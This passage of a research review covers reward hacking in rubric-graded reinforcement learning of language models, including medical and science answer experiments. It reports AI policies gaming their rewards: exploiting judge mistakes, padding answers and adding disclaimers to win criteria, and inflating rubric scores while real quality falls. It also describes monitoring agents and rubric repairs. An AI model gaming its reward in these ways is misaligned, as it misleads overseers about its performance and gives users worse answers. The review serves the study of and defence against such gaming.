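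The prediction multiplies how often the policy produces a trick by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per training step. If 2% of them use trick A and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the judge rewards trick A about 3.1 times per step. If 1% use trick B and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, it rewards trick B about 2.3 times. The policy should therefore exploit trick A first, even though trick B fools the judge more often when it is used.

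This calculation correctly identified the first trick in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six. Testing a judge on known tricks is therefore not enough for an audit, because the result also depends on what the policy tends to write. In one comparison of two judges, the one that was more accurate on ordinary answers was also more exploitable. On hard problems, policies exploited it in all three runs and the less accurate judge in one.

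Exploitation occurred only on hard problems because GRPO scores each answer against its group's average. A false acceptance barely stands out when the judge accepts most of the group's answers, but it can be the group's only success when nearly all the honest attempts fail. Lyu and colleagues calculated that an accepted trick carried about 2.6 times as strong a training signal on hard problems as on easy ones. The same could happen with a difficult rubric, where a policy that can't meet the criteria would gain the most from false credit.

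The researchers also used rules to block individual tricks. In the two runs where they blocked the trick the policy had exploited first, the policy switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

The setting is quite different from rubric training. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, the judges checked answers against a key, and the policy almost never produced the tricks until the researchers fine-tuned it to. Without that fine-tuning, it did not exploit the judges within 300 steps.

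### Noticing it in time

Outside the laboratory, a reward can favour a feature that nobody would think to look for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit partly to training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, where a reward had unintentionally favoured such metaphors. This resembles CHERRL's bias for particular words, except that nobody planted it. Whether or not this reward came from a rubric, the case shows that a reward can have a bias its designers didn't intend.

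According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore mentioned nearly 80 times as often per response in Nerdy mode as in other modes, but the habit spread to those modes through a feedback loop in training. OpenAI says this differed from faults that show up as a sudden drop in a test score, because one goblin in an answer is harmless and the pattern became obvious only over several generations of models.

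The CHERRL researchers built an agent to look for such patterns in training records. It has access to the prompts, the rubrics, the policy's answers and the overall scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. It samples answers from early, middle and late in training, guesses what has changed, counts how often the suspected feature appears, and narrows down the training step at which the feature took hold.

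Across the six runs with hacking, the better version of the agent missed the reference dates by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the three-part format, where the date itself is uncertain. A simpler monitor, which examined three answers at each of 16 fixed points in training, detected no hacking in three of the six runs. At about five cents per run, the agent is cheap enough to use routinely. But every run in the test contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a healthy run.

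The agent was also better at identifying when hacking began than why. In the health run that rewarded a polite tone, hacking began at step 68. One version of the agent put the start at step 75 and blamed padding with commentary about the answer, while another put it at step 83 and blamed growing length. Either warning would have come early enough to save most of the run. But a developer who turned either diagnosis into a new criterion would have penalised padding and left the reward for polite phrases in place.

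## Why can answers get worse when the rubric is applied correctly?

A better judge prevents much of the false credit, but it can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues studied this second problem with the medical policy they had trained using GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two training judges. The three reference judges compared the trained policy's answers to 500 prompts with the untrained model's, once using each prompt's rubric and once without seeing it. Without the rubric, they rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

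The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Neither comparison used the training judge, so its mistakes can't explain the reversal.

| Rating without the rubric | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
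| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges gave the trained policy lower overall ratings, by between 0.74 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 1.39 (Gemini 3 Pro). On 432 prompts, majority vote produced a clear winner both with and without the rubric. On 304 of those, the judges chose the trained policy when they used the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't.

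A weak training judge made the damage worse. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B, though these figures seem to come from GPT-5.4's ratings alone. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31 points. The stronger judge therefore reduced the loss by more than half in medicine and by about four-fifths in science. Even in the best of the four runs (science with the stronger judge), the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

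### What the criteria reward

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics focus too much on what to include and too little on what to avoid. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the 500 rubrics by what the judge has to check for each one.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
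| Lists required items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Avoids something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

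The policy improved most on safety disclaimers, but the judges' safety ratings didn't rise. The policy can add "consult a healthcare provider" to almost any medical answer, regardless of the details of the case.

These weights penalized the policy only slightly for failing absence-based criteria. Meeting more presence-based criteria raised its average score by about 13.4 points out of 100, while the decline on absence-based criteria lowered it by about 0.2. If the policy had stopped meeting absence-based criteria altogether, it would have lost only about 4.4 points, far less than it gained on presence-based criteria.

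Even in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, presence-based criteria carry 76.1% of the weight, compared with 22.5% for absence-based ones.

### How a worse answer earns a higher score

Suppose someone asks what to do about a blister on their heel from new shoes. A short answer tells them to cover it with a plaster, leave it unbroken, wear other shoes until it heals, and see a doctor if redness spreads or pus appears. An invented 20-point rubric gives this answer 5 points for the advice on covering the blister, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, and 2 for containing no medical errors. The table shows how the score changes as the answer gets longer.

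| Addition to the answer | Criterion affected | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10/20 |
| Warm skin, as a third sign of infection | Lists at least three signs of infection (3) | 13/20 |
| A warning for people with diabetes | Names a condition that raises the risk (3) | 16/20 |
| A paragraph on friction | Explains the cause (2) | 18/20 |
| Headings | Uses headings (2) | 20/20 |
| A false claim that every blister needs antibiotic cream | Contains no medical errors (2) | 18/20 |
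| Six paragraphs on the history of shoes | None | 18/20 |

Every verdict is correct, and presence-based criteria carry 90% of the weight, as in Mahmoud's data. Some of the additions are useful, especially the warning about diabetes. But the final answer scores 0.90 and the short one 0.50, even though the final answer contains a false claim and makes the advice hard to find.

A second false claim would not reduce the reward any further, because the answer has already failed the only criterion about errors. Mahmoud's policy would often have been in this position, because even before training it met only 36.2% of the correctness criteria by weight.

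### Why a rubric can't list every fault

A rubric writer can usually take the desired content from a reference answer or a clinical guideline, but no equivalent source lists everything that could go wrong. An answer about a blister might recommend unnecessary antibiotics, tell the reader to cut off the loose skin, cite a study that doesn't exist, or frighten the reader about a trivial injury. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that an answer can also be bloated, off-topic or overconfident.

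The rubric's writer can name particular faults, such as recommending antibiotic cream, and a judge can look for those easily, but the list will never be complete. A general criterion such as "contains no medical errors" covers every false statement, but the judge has to assess every claim and know which ones are true. That is harder than confirming that an answer mentions diabetes, which only requires finding a sentence.

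A judge is less likely to assess every claim correctly when an answer is long. Suppose it assesses each claim correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It would then assess every claim correctly in about 74% of answers with 10 claims, but in only about 40% of answers with 30.

Rubrics can also leave out what the user wants. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which describes a method for writing expert rubrics, gives the example of a request to "improve my Spanish". A rubric based only on the literal words rewards lists of beginner vocabulary, whatever the context suggests about the learner. To avoid this, the rubric writers read several answers and restate the user's purpose in their own words before they write criteria.

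### Doubts about the evidence

Mahmoud and colleagues asked even the judges who worked without the rubric to rate conciseness as one of five qualities, and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is quite close to the trained policy's main weakness, so the drop in overall ratings partly reflects the instructions. However, language-model judges often favour longer answers, which would have raised the policy's ratings.

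The instructions also based the factual correctness rating on the number of false claims: 7 for none, 5 for one or two, and 3 for three or four. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 10 claims has one error and gets a 5, while an answer with 30 claims has three and gets a 3. The policy's answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778 during training, so this rating could have fallen even if the share of false claims stayed the same.

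The researchers' own analysis is consistent with this. They counted the claims in answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training. Hard prompts tend to have both lower rubric scores and more errors, which can hide a link between the two, so the researchers compared each prompt's results with that prompt's average. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but not a higher proportion of incorrect claims (−0.01).

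This method removes differences between prompts, but the rubric scores and the number of claims could still have risen during training for separate reasons. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a cause. To do so, they would have needed to train another policy on rubrics with a different balance of criteria, which they name as a next step.

They also tested the same trained policy on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24. They say this smaller drop is consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics, and the judges who gave the ratings didn't see them, so their balance can't explain the smaller drop. A more likely reason is that the answers lengthened less, to 1.7 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times on the other prompts.

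### Later tests

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal in medicine with two newer policies, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, each trained three times. In one case, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and, according to the judge, failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One required the answer not to bury its advice about emergency care in a long text.

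The paper also provides evidence about omitted criteria that doesn't depend on correlations. When the researchers added a recommendation for an unwarranted, high-risk test to the untrained model's answers, the reward rose by 0.3 points, compared with 1.1 points for a harmless paraphrase. No criterion prohibited the recommendation, so the reward didn't penalize it. When the researchers changed how the reward combined the same criteria, the recommendation lowered it by only 1.4 points. The paper treats aggregation as the main cause of the decline in answer quality, but changing the aggregation can't fully make up for a missing criterion.

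Another edit makes it harder to tell judge errors from incomplete rubrics. Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for raised the reward by 22.7 points in medicine and 10.8 in science. A judge that applied the rubric strictly would give no credit for such material, so either the material happened to meet some criteria anyway or the judge gave credit that the rubric didn't support.

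The decline also varied by subject. Scores on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition, fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Only the science rubrics had negative weights, yet science scores still fell, while writing scores rose without them. The balance between rewards and penalties therefore doesn't predict the result by itself, although the subjects differ in other ways too.

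Removing the rubric doesn't produce a neutral measure of quality, because judges without one can disagree sharply. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in about 90% of the pairs where it had a clear preference, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in about 1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently favored the trained policy's answers because they were more complete, despite their extra length.

A test with an answer key avoids this problem. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, cites an experiment in which another team trained Qwen3-32B with rubrics. The model's score rose from 9.46 to 33.17 on HealthBench Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, but fell from 22.41 to 17.55 on MedXpertQA Text, a multiple-choice medical test.

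Rubrics may not have caused that loss, because NAVER's team saw a similar trade-off after ordinary fine-tuning on medical conversations. The loss also seems avoidable. The team trained separate models for different medical tasks, then combined what those models had learned into one. With extended reasoning turned off, the combined model's HealthBench Hard score rose from 22.95 to 41.87, and its score didn't fall on any of four multiple-choice tests.

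### What people have checked

None of these experiments had people compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's. Mahmoud's human experts checked verdicts on single criteria, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared its main judge with physicians one criterion at a time. The judge agreed with physicians almost as much as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the gap was wider for criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). A trained policy's long answers may therefore be among the hardest for the judge to assess.

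*MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, had physicians grade answers with the same rubrics as the language-model judges. The physicians agreed with the judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other. This is good evidence that models can apply a medical rubric, but because the physicians used the same rubrics, their grades can't show what those rubrics omit. *Health-SCORE* (2026) has a similar limitation. It tests models on physician-written rubrics, including HealthBench's, rather than on its own training criteria, but most of HealthBench's weight also goes to presence-based criteria.

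*Doctor-R1* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a model for medical consultations, comes closest to a direct human test. People judging from a patient's point of view preferred the model to the others in every category, and two licensed physicians rated its clinical competence highly. These results are encouraging for this kind of training, but a model can beat its competitors and still give worse answers than it would have if trained with a better reward.

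Even with direct human comparisons, researchers might need many cases and raters to detect a modest loss of quality, because raters often disagree. In *ClinAlign* (2026), which built medical rubrics from physicians' preferences, the physicians agreed unanimously on 55.2% of cases and split two to one on the rest. Three people choosing between two answers at random would be unanimous 25% of the time.

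### Adding criteria for padding and error

Developers could add the missing criteria, as Meta and Moonshot AI did for self-praise. This can work for a fault that someone has foreseen. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added one criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With that criterion, and before any training, recommending the unwarranted test lowered the score by 4.6 points instead of raising it by 0.3.

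Training with the new criterion raised the policy's appropriateness score by 8.2 points, recovering only about 29% of the loss from training with the weighted sum. This was despite the criterion carrying between a sixth and a third of the total weight, depending on the prompt, far more than all the absence-based criteria in Mahmoud's rubrics. The test also favoured the criterion, because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria used to calculate the score.

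The training judge had trouble applying this criterion. It failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, and a stronger judge that reviewed a sample of those verdicts found about half unjustified. Adding terms from the rubric to an answer raised the failure rate to 81.7%, while deleting the answer's most important sentence raised it only to 57.1%. The criterion was supposed to protect the answer's usefulness, but in practice it mostly penalised extra text.

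Shortening answers alone doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers halved the maximum length during training without adding the criterion, answers became 42% shorter, but the appropriateness score rose by only 1.1 points. A shorter answer could still omit or obscure the key decision.

Criteria about truth have a similar problem. Mahmoud's rubrics already included some. After training, the policy met them slightly more often, but judges without the rubric rated its factual correctness lower. The two measures aren't equivalent, since one applies particular criteria and the other counts errors in the whole answer. Still, giving those criteria more weight might not have helped much, because the results on them didn't reflect the decline.

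Some researchers no longer try to foresee every fault. *MetaRubric* (2026), for example, revises its criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. This still requires a way to recognise errors that the current rubric doesn't mention.

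## Which repairs reduce the exploitation, and by how much?

Developers can look for gaps in a rubric before training, revise the criteria when the policy exposes a gap during training, or keep the wording and change how they calculate the reward from it. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on medical and scientific questions, and have nearly always relied on a stronger language model to judge the results.

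### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in rubrics by trying to exploit them. In their method, RubricArmor, one model writes a short rubric from the prompt. An attacker model then writes an answer meant to meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the answer's flaw. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only the city's name, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

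An attack succeeds only if the judge gives the answer full marks and another model, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the defect is real and does substantial harm. A repair model then makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the defect. The system keeps the change if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

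Across nine sets of labelled comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini chose the better answer 70.1% of the time with rubrics written directly from the prompt, 74.0% with rubrics refined by the method from *Chasing the Tail*, and 77.1% with RubricArmor's rubrics. The repaired rubrics were hardly any longer, averaging 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, up from 4.4.

Writing out the bad answers seems to help. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but weren't deliberately flawed. The benefit also depends on which model writes the rubrics. On the same benchmark, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's rubrics, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1's.

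Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on 2,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with GPT-4.1-mini as the training judge and GPT-4.1 as the referee. The table gives the policies' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Policy | Before training | Rubric written directly | *Chasing the Tail* rubric | RubricArmor rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
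| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 31.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

Repairing the rubric added 0.7 to 6.2 points over a directly written rubric, and the smallest gain could easily be noise on a test of 805 instructions. Without the length adjustment, the 7B policy did slightly better with the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics, which suggests part of their advantage came from longer answers. Yang and colleagues call this "indirect evidence" that their method reduces reward hacking.

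The attacker in these experiments was also a different model from the policy. Lyu and colleagues found that the trick a policy uses first depends on how often the policy already writes it. An attacker that tends to write different tricks may therefore lead to repairs for exploits the policy would never have found, and miss ones it will find.

RubricArmor is especially likely to miss padding, because an accurate answer at twice the necessary length might not count as a substantial failure. It also responds only to answers that get full marks, so a policy can still gain from padding that raises its score from 60% to 80%.

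### Revising the rubric during training

Yang and colleagues object that methods which update the rubric during training can react only to faults the policy has already produced, though these are the faults this particular policy is prone to.

OnlineRubrics (Rezaei et al., 2025) adds criteria to its rubric during training. At every step, a language model compares an answer from the current policy with one from a control policy and adds criteria that the rubric lacks. DR Tulu, a system for research tasks, uses evolving rubrics that draw on search results. During training, it adds criteria for newly found useful content and for bad habits that appear in the policy's answers.

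In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared OnlineRubrics with their own method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts. Every method used the same training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which they chose from five candidates because its verdicts best matched those of three frontier models. GPT-5.4 then compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, without seeing a rubric and with the same instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues used.

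The policy trained on the ordinary weighted sum won only 3.1% of these comparisons, so choosing the judge carefully was not enough to protect it. OnlineRubrics raised the win rate to 10.6%, and on HealthBench prompts it raised the rate from 7.1% to 22.1%. Its answers were still 3.6 times as long as the untrained model's, compared with 3.8 times under the ordinary weighted sum.

The gain is probably small partly because the new criteria are added to the same weighted sum. The OnlineRubrics policy met more presence-based criteria than the ordinary policy (38.5% against 35.3%) and about the same share of absence-based criteria (36.9% against 37.2%). It had apparently learned to include more of what the criteria called for without getting better at leaving things out.

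None of the experiments described here tests DR Tulu's rubrics in a comparable way, so they don't show how much those rubrics reduce exploitation.

A rubric that changes at every step is also harder for people to supervise. The policy may be trained on criteria that the developer never approved, and scores from different stages no longer measure the same thing. Shan and Shao warn that updating the criteria and the policy together could create feedback loops and gradually change what the criteria reward.

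### Ignoring a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the wording of the criteria unchanged but omits a random share of them from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. The rewards for all 16 answers to a prompt use the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares the answers with one another. The judge still grades each answer on the full rubric, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

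Dropout is meant to stop the policy from relying on any one criterion. A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the rest of the answer contains. With dropout, the summary adds nothing to the reward at the steps where that criterion doesn't count.

Before GRPO rescales the scores, dropout shrinks every answer's average lead over its group by the same factor, which makes no difference to training. What it adds is noise:

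variance of an answer's lead = f(1 − f) × sum of (w·δ)² over all criteria

Suppose half the criteria are dropped at random. One answer beats its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four. Both keep an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation of that lead is 2 points for the first answer and 1 for the second. Noisier signals slow learning, so the policy should pick up single-criterion tricks more slowly than broad improvements. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. The same noise would also slow the policy in learning a single important thing, such as when to call an ambulance.

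During training, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers of Qwen3 policies of three sizes. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to HealthBench's hard questions or to ResearchQA, a set of questions about published research. The table compares Claude's average scores late in training (steps 400 to 600) with the best score the policy reached without dropout.

| Policy and subject | Best score, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
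|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the 8B policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. In every row, stopping at the peak without dropout would have given a better policy than continuing to train with dropout, though a single best score is partly luck. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop. Developers who can run regular checks with a stronger judge, or use a warning sign such as the self-internalization gap, gain less from it.

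In medicine, the gains are also smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers trained the 4B medical policy twice with half the criteria dropped, and it scored 26.2 and 23.1, against 23.2 without dropout. The 3.1-point difference between the two runs is larger than any medical gain in the table. It weakens the recommendation to drop 30–50% of the criteria, which comes from single medical runs whose late scores ranged only from 27.7 to 30.1. The gains in science are more convincing, especially the 6 to 7 points for the largest policy.

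Rubrics often state the same requirement in several criteria, so removing criteria at random may still leave the requirement in place. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and removes each group as a unit, so the shared requirement disappears half the time.

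The grouping is imperfect. In a published rubric about nursemaid's elbow, an arm injury in small children, one block requires the answer to give the peak age as 2 to 3 years. A criterion in another block requires the same figure in a separate sentence, so the policy can still earn credit for it when the first block is gone.

In the reported results, Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of policy size and subject. The largest gain, for the 4B medical policy, comes from comparing the later of two runs of each method. Ordinary dropout won by 1.1 points in the earlier pair of runs, so Block Dropout's average lead across both pairs is less than one point.

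All these scores come from rubrics, although a better judge applied them and the criteria were new to the policy. They show that dropout reduces false credit, but they can't show whether it prevents the problem Mahmoud and colleagues found, where answers score better on a rubric but are judged worse without one.

### Making criteria pass or fail together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of that problem to the weighted sum and proposes ProRubric as a remedy. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts each rubric's criteria, typically 20 to 30, into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. For an urgent medical case, the groups might cover ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests, and deciding where the patient should go.

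The model rewrites each group as a paragraph about what a good answer achieves. The paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the whole group fail. The training judge, a smaller model called Doubao-mini, gives one verdict per group, and the reward is the weighted share of groups that pass.

Grouping changes what a single criterion is worth:

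value of meeting a criterion = group's share of the total weight × probability that the answer meets all the others in the group

Suppose a group has four criteria and half the total weight. If the answer meets each of the other three half the time, independently, then meeting the fourth adds about 0.06 to the expected reward. If the answer always meets the other three, the fourth adds 0.5. The policy therefore gains little from meeting a few easy criteria and much more from completing the group. With an ordinary sum and equal weights, the fourth criterion would add 0.125 in both cases.

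ProRubric raised the appropriateness score of a four-billion-parameter model to 36.8, from 26.0 with the weighted sum, but this was still far below the untrained model's score. With eight billion parameters, the score rose from 29.5 to 45.8. Each figure is an average of three runs, so this evidence is firmer than most of the evidence for dropout. On a question about a baby with a fever, the ProRubric policy's answer met both of the physicians' criteria in about 5,300 characters, half the length of the answer from the policy trained on the weighted sum.

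ProRubric seems to delay part of the damage. In separate runs, the weighted-sum policy fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps, while the ProRubric policy still scored 50.3. By the end, the weighted-sum policy scored 23.8 and the ProRubric policy 35.3. ProRubric still adds up points across groups, so a policy can still earn points by including extra material. The ProRubric policy's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

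Judge models that saw no rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric improved the medical answers. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer to ProRubric's in 33%, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80%.

It isn't clear how much the strictness matters. Giving partial credit for each group left the score almost unchanged at 36.3, and merging everything into one group gave 36.9. Removing the failure clauses lowered the score to 34.5, but scores vary by about that much between runs. In all of these versions, no criterion earns points on its own.

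The researchers fine-tuned the same model on about 26,000 ready-made answers, each the best of six according to its rubric. This method doesn't optimise a reward, yet it produced the paper's highest appropriateness score, 66.3, well above the untrained model's. Its HealthBench score matched ProRubric's, but it lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a medical exam, and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond. At the larger model size, the GPQA loss was 12 points. A rubric may do less harm when it is used to select examples than when a policy trains against it for hundreds of steps.

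### Charging for every unnecessary sentence

Ryu and colleagues attribute the problem to ordinary rubrics measuring recall (the share of the desired content that an answer includes) but not precision (the share of the answer that belongs there). Their reward, FORK, combines the two.

To calculate precision, the judge first splits the answer into sentences. For every criterion the answer meets, the judge identifies the sentences that contribute to it, and those sentences share one credit equally. A sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold, which the judge sets after seeing all the credits. The judge also checks whether each sentence is true. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and true, and the reward is:

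reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β at 1, this is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low. A larger β gives recall more weight.

In the earlier blister example, the short answer scored 0.50 on its rubric and the padded one 0.90. Suppose eight of the padded answer's 40 sentences are necessary and true. Its precision is then 0.20, so its reward falls to 0.33. Only two of the short answer's four sentences count as necessary, because the rubric includes covering the blister and when to see a doctor, but not leaving the blister unbroken or changing shoes. The short answer's precision and recall are both 0.50, so its reward is 0.50, which is now higher than the padded answer's.

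The example also shows a weakness of FORK, which penalises useful content that the rubric's writer forgot, whereas an ordinary rubric only gives it no credit. If the policy deleted the sound advice about leaving the blister unbroken and changing shoes, precision would rise to 1.00 and the reward to 0.67.

Ryu and colleagues tested their measure by deleting sentences from 40 answers, starting with those it had classed as unnecessary. The rubric score barely changed until 40% of the sentences were gone, so the deleted sentences weren't earning points, but some might still have been useful to a reader. That risk is smaller with long rubrics such as theirs, and GPT-5.4 rated the FORK policy's answers as more complete than the untrained model's (5.73 against 4.83 out of 7).

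The medical results also include several simpler repairs. Two add or reweight criteria within the usual sum. In another, called "overall preference", the judge decides whether the policy's answer is better than the untrained model's, considering coverage, necessity and accuracy together.

| Reward | Wins against untrained model | Wins on HealthBench prompts | Length (untrained = 1) | Rubric score |
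|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3.1% | 7.1% | 3.8 | 35.7 |
| Sum plus two general criteria | 4.3% | 18.5% | 3.5 | 37.6 |
| Sum with heavier absence-based criteria | 8.5% | 6.3% | 3.7 | 36.4 |
| OnlineRubrics | 10.6% | 22.1% | 3.6 | 38.7 |
| Overall preference | 65.4% | 71.6% | 1.5 | 27.5 |
| FORK, necessity judged directly | 44.0% | 63.4% | 1.8 | 33.8 |
| FORK | 68.0% | 74.1% | 1.5 | 32.5 |

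FORK's policy was the most preferred on both sets of prompts. It scored about three points lower on the rubric than the weighted sum did, but setting β to 1.25 recovered those points. In science, FORK raised the win rate from 38.6% to 61.5%.

FORK mostly prevented harm to factual accuracy but didn't improve it over the untrained model. GPT-5.4 rated factual correctness at 4.81 out of 7 for FORK, 4.90 for the untrained model and 3.77 for the weighted sum. FORK also gives the judge much more work, because it must split each answer, match the parts to criteria and check facts in addition to the usual grading.

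### Editing words or changing the algorithm

The two general criteria in Ryu and colleagues' table require every claim in the answer to be correct and every part to be necessary, with "nothing repeated, padded, tangential, or included only to sound thorough". Adding both to the rubric raised the win rate from 3.1% to 4.3%. When the judge instead applied the same two standards to each sentence, and the reward combined the result with the rubric score by harmonic mean, the win rate was 44.0%. The standards were nearly the same, so most of the difference must come from how the reward used them.

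An answer can fail a criterion about the whole text only once, as with the false claims in the blister example, whereas a sentence-by-sentence measure penalizes each failing sentence. A fixed length limit, such as Kimi K2's token budget, also discourages padding, but it doesn't distinguish necessary sentences from unnecessary ones.

The weight of the new criteria probably matters too. The medical rubrics average about 30 criteria, so adding two can easily have little effect on the reward. *Rubric Armor*'s rubrics have four or five equally weighted criteria, so rewriting one affects about a fifth of the reward. This may help explain why rewording criteria produced useful gains there.

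In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping the medical criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 points of appropriateness. In science, regrouping the criteria verbatim, or rewriting them one by one and still summing their scores, recovered at most 3.2 of the points lost in training. ProRubric, which does both and leaves the optimiser unchanged, recovered 7.5. Its regrouping and rewording are hard to separate, because the rule that a group passes or fails as a whole is part of the text that the judge reads.

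The overall-preference reward is another case where wording worked once the judge no longer added up points. Its instructions name the same faults as the two general criteria, yet the policy trained with it won 65.4% of comparisons with the untrained model. That test favours this policy because it was trained to beat the untrained model. The policy also had the lowest rubric score of the trained policies, and the reward gives developers a single verdict instead of a record for each criterion.

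### How far to trust the referees

The referee's instructions can change these results greatly. Ryu and colleagues repeated some of their medical comparisons with a referee prompt from the OnlineRubrics paper. FORK's win rate rose from 68.0% to 84.8%, but a variant that wrote its precision criteria for each prompt before training overtook it, rising from 20.7% to 88.6%. The original instructions, from Mahmoud and colleagues, emphasized brevity and accuracy more, which are close to what FORK rewards.

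Ryu and colleagues left the weighted-sum methods out of this second comparison because those methods had done so badly in the first. OnlineRubrics might have done much better with the instructions its developers used, so its 10.6% is a weak reason to dismiss it.

Language models were the referees for all the main results on trained policies, and none of these papers reports having people compare the policies' answers. ProRubric's evidence is the most closely tied to human judgement, because physicians wrote the criteria for appropriateness and the researchers checked the referee against physicians' labels. However, the referee, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also wrote ProRubric's groups. When the researchers had a different model write them, the appropriateness score changed by less than two points.

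The evaluation also included tests with answer keys, which can be scored without a judge. On MedQA, the smaller policy scored 65.2 before training, 62.6 after training with the weighted sum and 65.1 after training with ProRubric. The larger policy lost almost nothing with the weighted sum, so ProRubric had little to repair.

None of these papers trains a policy with two of the named repairs together. Yang and colleagues describe RubricArmor as complementary to Rubric Dropout but don't test the combination. The nearest attempt is a version of FORK that writes new precision criteria at every training step, similar to how OnlineRubrics adds criteria to its rubric. It won 14.3% of comparisons under the original instructions and 65.2% under the other instructions. Both rates were lower than those of FORK with a fixed definition of precision.

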